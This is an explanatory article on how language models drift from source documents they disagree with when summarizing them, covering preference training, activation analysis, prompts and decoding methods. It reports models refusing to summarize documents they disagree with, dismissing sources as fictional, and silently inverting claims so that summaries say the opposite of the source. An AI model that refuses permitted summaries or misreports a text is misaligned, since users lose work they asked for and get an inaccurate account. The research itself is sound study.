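| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled the gap in every model, and the final stage did little to close it.

The kind of failure also changed after preference training. On safety topics (social stereotypes and misinformation about health and science), Tulu-3 70B was faithful to 90.9% of the documents it disagreed with after supervised fine-tuning, but only 36.3% after preference training. Most of the new failures were silent inversions, the clearest form of drift, in which the summary replaces the source's claim with its opposite. These rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

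A wide gap can reflect refusals rather than drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap of the 22 models tested, at 32.3 points, but on safety topics it refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and silently inverted only 1.3%.

Larger models also tended to have wider gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. A larger model stores more facts that a document can contradict, but it may also learn more from preference training, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two explains the wider gap.

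### Removing the safety examples

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that preference pairs often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer. To test the influence of safety training, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu-3 data twice, once with all the examples and once without those in which the assistant refused, gave warnings or otherwise tried to avoid harm. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The gaps were as follows:

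| Training | Safety topics | Facts and maths | Contested topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all examples | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Supervised, no safety examples | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 |
| Preference, all examples | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 |
| Preference, no safety examples | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 |

After preference training, removing the safety examples narrowed the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points and widened it on facts and maths by 4.2 points. This suggests the gap has two separate causes: training to be careful with harmful content, and the model's reliance on its own knowledge.

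The increase on facts and maths is weak evidence because it rests on 248 pairs of documents and could be due to chance. The table has stronger evidence for a second cause, which is that the document is false. Without safety examples, the gap on facts and maths still grew from 10.3 to 25.0 points during preference training, even though errors such as a wrong integral are harmless. Most of the gap on safety topics also remained without those examples. A document claiming that vaccines permanently alter human DNA is both harmful and false, so a model could depart from it for either reason.

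How the researchers chose which examples to remove may explain part of the override that remained. They kept answers that corrected a factual error without a safety motive. The model could still have learned from these that a good answer corrects mistakes, even when the user only wants a summary.

### What the training rewards

A reward model is a program that learns from preference pairs to score answers. Zahraei and colleagues used Tulu-3's reward model to look for signs that the preference data favored unfaithful summaries. For each document, they used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful answer, so that the two would differ little except in how they treated the claim.

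The faithful answer scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested topics, 78.6% on safety topics and 78.0% on facts and maths. For simple falsehoods, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, it scored higher in only 23.1% of pairs. Models may learn from the preference data to correct the source when it makes claims like these.

But the scores don't match where models fail most. The faithful answer won 93.9% of the time in the largest set of social stereotypes, yet the final Tulu-3 8B was faithful to only 50.0% of documents asserting stereotypes, compared with 67.3% of those asserting simple falsehoods.

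The result also depended on whether the summaries were real or built from templates. Among real summaries, the unfaithful ones scored slightly higher than the faithful ones on safety topics, though the difference could be chance. Real unfaithful summaries are often fluent corrections, and the reward model may score them highly for their writing.

Another test followed OLMo-3 7B through training, starting with the base model. The researchers had the final version write 128 summaries of each document, then calculated how much the document raised each summary's probability at every stage of training. On safety topics, the advantage of faithful summaries fell during preference training and only partly recovered. On facts and maths, the advantage ended higher than in the base model.

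That last result seems to conflict with the FaithGap on facts and maths, which grew from 9.7 points after supervised fine-tuning to 15.3 in the final model. Both results can be right because the calculation subtracts how probable the summary would be without the document. In the earlier next-word example, the salt report made "more" fourteen times as likely, but the model could still write "fewer". A model can become more responsive to documents and still override them more often if its own expectations also become stronger.

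### Inside the model

Language models process text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from other words in the text. A feed-forward network then transforms the information at each word separately, and it holds much of what the model learned in training.

Jeripity Venkata summarizes Sun and colleagues' (2025) account of how attention heads and feed-forward layers can produce an unfaithful answer. Some attention heads copy information from the text, but the model can lose it before writing the answer. Feed-forward layers can also add so much stored knowledge that it overwrites what the heads copied. In the salt trial, the heads would copy "more strokes" from the report, while the feed-forward layers would push the answer toward "fewer".

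Jeripity Venkata also cites Jin and colleagues (2024), who found that some attention heads mainly retrieve stored knowledge while others mainly bring in information from the text. Stored knowledge doesn't always override the text. In another 2024 study, Cheng and colleagues found that models often failed to give answers they had stored when an unrelated passage came before the question.

This account fits cases where a model replaces one fact with another, like the restored names in Wikipedia texts. It is less clear how it would explain why a model refuses or calls the source misinformation.

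Zahraei and colleagues looked for the cause of such responses in Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. They used 82 matched pairs of documents, with one version of each making a claim the model accepts and the other a claim it rejects. They then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, at the end of each document. A single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in the differences between the two versions, so switching from the accepted claim to the rejected one shifted the activations in much the same way each time.

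The researchers then removed this component while the model summarized 30 documents that contradicted its prior beliefs. Faithful summaries rose from 18 to 28, as 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful and one faithful summary became unfaithful. In a separate test on 100 documents, they instead pushed the activations along a similar direction, a technique called activation steering, and the share of faithful summaries rose from 76% to 93%. The strength of the push needs careful adjustment, because the benefit collapsed at about twice the best strength.

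One end of the direction corresponded to "according" and its translations in more than ten languages, and the other to words such as "despite", "although" and "unfortunately", so it seems to separate reporting a source's claims from keeping a distance from them. Zahraei and colleagues call it an "override direction" because it doesn't appear to represent faithfulness in general.

These experiments show that changing the activations can change how the model reports a claim, but they don't show how widely this works. The researchers chose the 30 documents partly for how strongly the model's activations differed between the two versions. When they scored the results with an LLM judge instead of keywords, only four of six unfaithful summaries became faithful. They also found the direction using only safety topics, so a model might override a wrong date or integral in another way.

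Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues ran an earlier, much cruder experiment in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2024), removing half the weights from models such as Llama 2. The pruned models invented less in their summaries and reused more of the source's words. This could be because they had lost some of the knowledge that competes with the source. But the researchers used ordinary news, legal and medical texts, and didn't test whether these texts contradicted what the models knew. Pruning also made the models worse at predicting text in general, which might have led them to copy more from the source.

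### Telling the model to stick to the text

Changing the prompt is much easier than changing the model. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text and not their "interior knowledge", the models restored names about half as often.

Zahraei and colleagues tried a similar instruction on 15 models, telling them to report only what the document stated, without adding their own "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each of seven of them was faithful to documents it disagreed with.

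| Model | All topics: plain request | All topics: with instruction | Social stereotypes: plain request | Social stereotypes: with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | 58.9% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | 68.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | 53.9% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | 25.2% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.0% | 93.5% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
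| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | 86.9% | 60.6% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% | 50.0% | 38.3% |

The instruction lowered the scores of four of the 15 models. The paper counts five, but one of those didn't change. One of the four fell by only 0.3 points, but two lost more than five, so the instruction isn't safe to use on a model without testing it first.

The two studies' findings on prompts are compatible. Both found a large improvement in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report the instruction's effect only for OpenAI models, while the models that did worse in Zahraei and colleagues' study were all open models from other developers. The measures also differed, with Li and colleagues counting restored names and Zahraei and colleagues counting any summary that failed to report the claim, including refusals.

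Gemma-3 12B did worse partly because the instruction ruled out disclaimers. With a plain request, it often reported a stereotype as the document stated it and then added a separate note that the claim was false, which counts as a faithful summary. With the instruction, these notes disappeared, and the model often failed to report the claim faithfully. Apparently, it would repeat some offensive claims only if it could add a disclaimer.

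That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Gemma-3 27B had also used disclaimers, on 24.4% of the safety documents it disagreed with. With the same instruction, it reported more of the claims faithfully. A better prompt might ask for the document's claim first and allow a separate note if the model disagrees, but Zahraei and colleagues didn't test one.

The instruction didn't prevent every inversion, even in the models it helped most. One document said that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary, written with the instruction, said that the study had found consistent evidence "refuting" this.

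### Asking the model to reason first

Asking the models to think through a document before summarizing it widened the FaithGap in 17 of the 22. Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

The results by topic again suggest two causes. Reasoning widened the gap on facts and maths in 21 of the 22 models, but narrowed it on safety topics in nine. GPT-4o's gap rose from 15.7 to 27.0 points on facts and maths and fell from 39.6 to 34.2 on safety topics. The gap on facts and maths probably widened because a model working through a false calculation detects the mistake and hedges or corrects it.

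Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception on facts and maths, because reasoning made it distrust nearly everything. It was faithful to only 10.3% of the documents it disagreed with and 42.4% of those it agreed with. For about two-thirds of the documents it disagreed with, its reasoning described the source as untrustworthy and used this to justify not reporting the claim. It had started judging whether the claim was true, which is one way the Bayesian theory allows a single summary to drift.

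The test documents may have encouraged this suspicion. They described large international studies in confident language but gave little detail about the results, and Claude often called them fictional or satirical.

Real documents gave different results. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. On average, 40.9% of the summaries were unfaithful with a plain request, and 30.5% when the models reasoned first. Hedging was the most common failure with a plain request. Across both conditions, only two of 4,592 responses silently inverted a claim, perhaps because the posts were informal and less assertive than the texts in the artificial studies. But the posts had no matched versions consistent with the models' beliefs, so some of the hedging may occur whatever a post claims.

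### Training on faithful examples

If preference training teaches models to override documents, training on different preference pairs might reduce the override. Zahraei and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3 8B and redid the preference training with 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the better answer was a faithful summary of a document that conflicted with the model's beliefs, and the worse answer was an unfaithful one. The resulting model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after the usual preference training.

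Almost all the improvement was on safety topics, where faithfulness to documents the model disagreed with was 85.0%, up from 55.2% with the usual training. On facts and maths, it stayed at about 82%. The new pairs evidently addressed one of the two likely causes much more than the other.

The comparison with the usual training also makes the remedy look better than it was. Before any preference training, the same model had a gap of only 6.3 points in this test. The new pairs avoided much of the widening that the usual ones caused, but the gap still grew. Developers can't just skip preference training, because they use it to make models more helpful and safer. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test whether their version preserved those benefits.

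Ju, Wang and Zhang (*Faithfulness-QA*, 2026) built a much larger set of examples for training models to follow a text. They changed names, dates and numbers in passages to create 99,094 questions whose correct answers come from the altered text. A model that relies on its memory gets these questions wrong, so training on them should reward it for using the passage.

Their paper offers data and tools but no evidence that training on them works. Some of the altered texts are also implausible. One says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", which has the same problem as the passage that made London the US capital. A model that learned to copy an unexpected name might still reverse an unexpected medical finding, because reporting a finding often requires interpreting and rewording several sentences.

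### Changing how the model picks words

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed, leaves the model's weights alone. It calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the source and once without it. It then favors words that the source has made more likely:

new score = *p*(word with source) × [*p*(word with source) / *p*(word without source)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The method then divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1.

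Suppose a model is summarizing the contrary salt trial and has only two possible next words. It gives "more" a probability of 0.45 with the report and 0.10 without it. The probabilities for "fewer" are 0.55 and 0.90. A model that always picks the likelier word would get the finding wrong. With α at 0.5, which means taking a square root, the scores become:

- "more": 0.45 × √(0.45 / 0.10) = 0.955
- "fewer": 0.55 × √(0.55 / 0.90) = 0.430

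Dividing 0.955 by the total, 1.385, gives "more" a probability of about 0.69. The model would now report the finding correctly.

The method can also cause errors because it exaggerates any effect the source has on the model, including a misreading. Suppose an ordinary trial found fewer strokes, but a confusing sentence in its report lowers the probability of "fewer" from 0.90 to 0.60. The same adjustment would lower it further, to 0.38, and the model would wrongly report that strokes increased.

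*SARA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested context-aware decoding on summaries of news and how-to articles. On one set of news articles, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 70.5 to 83.6 with GPT-Neo, an early open model, but only from 91.3 to 93.1 with Llama 2. These were ordinary articles, so the gains show fewer unsupported statements in general, but not necessarily less drift on claims a model disbelieves.

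A fixed α is a compromise, since some words in a summary depend heavily on the source and others mainly serve the grammar. Liu and colleagues' method adjusts the strength at every word. It also calculates a third set of probabilities from the source's most important sentences, which a separate program selects. A small added network then assigns a weight to each set.

On the same news articles, this raised the consistency scores slightly further, to 85.2 for GPT-Neo and 94.0 for Llama 2. Part of that gain may come from the training, in which the researchers rewarded the added network for doing well on the same score. The selection step could also work poorly on a text like the salt report if the program doesn't identify a surprising result as important.

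Both methods require more computing than ordinary decoding, which runs the model once for each word. Context-aware decoding runs it twice. The adaptive version runs it three times and also needs the sentence selector and a trained network to set the weights. Both methods need the model's full word probabilities, so they are mainly useful to people who run the model themselves. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can change only the prompt.
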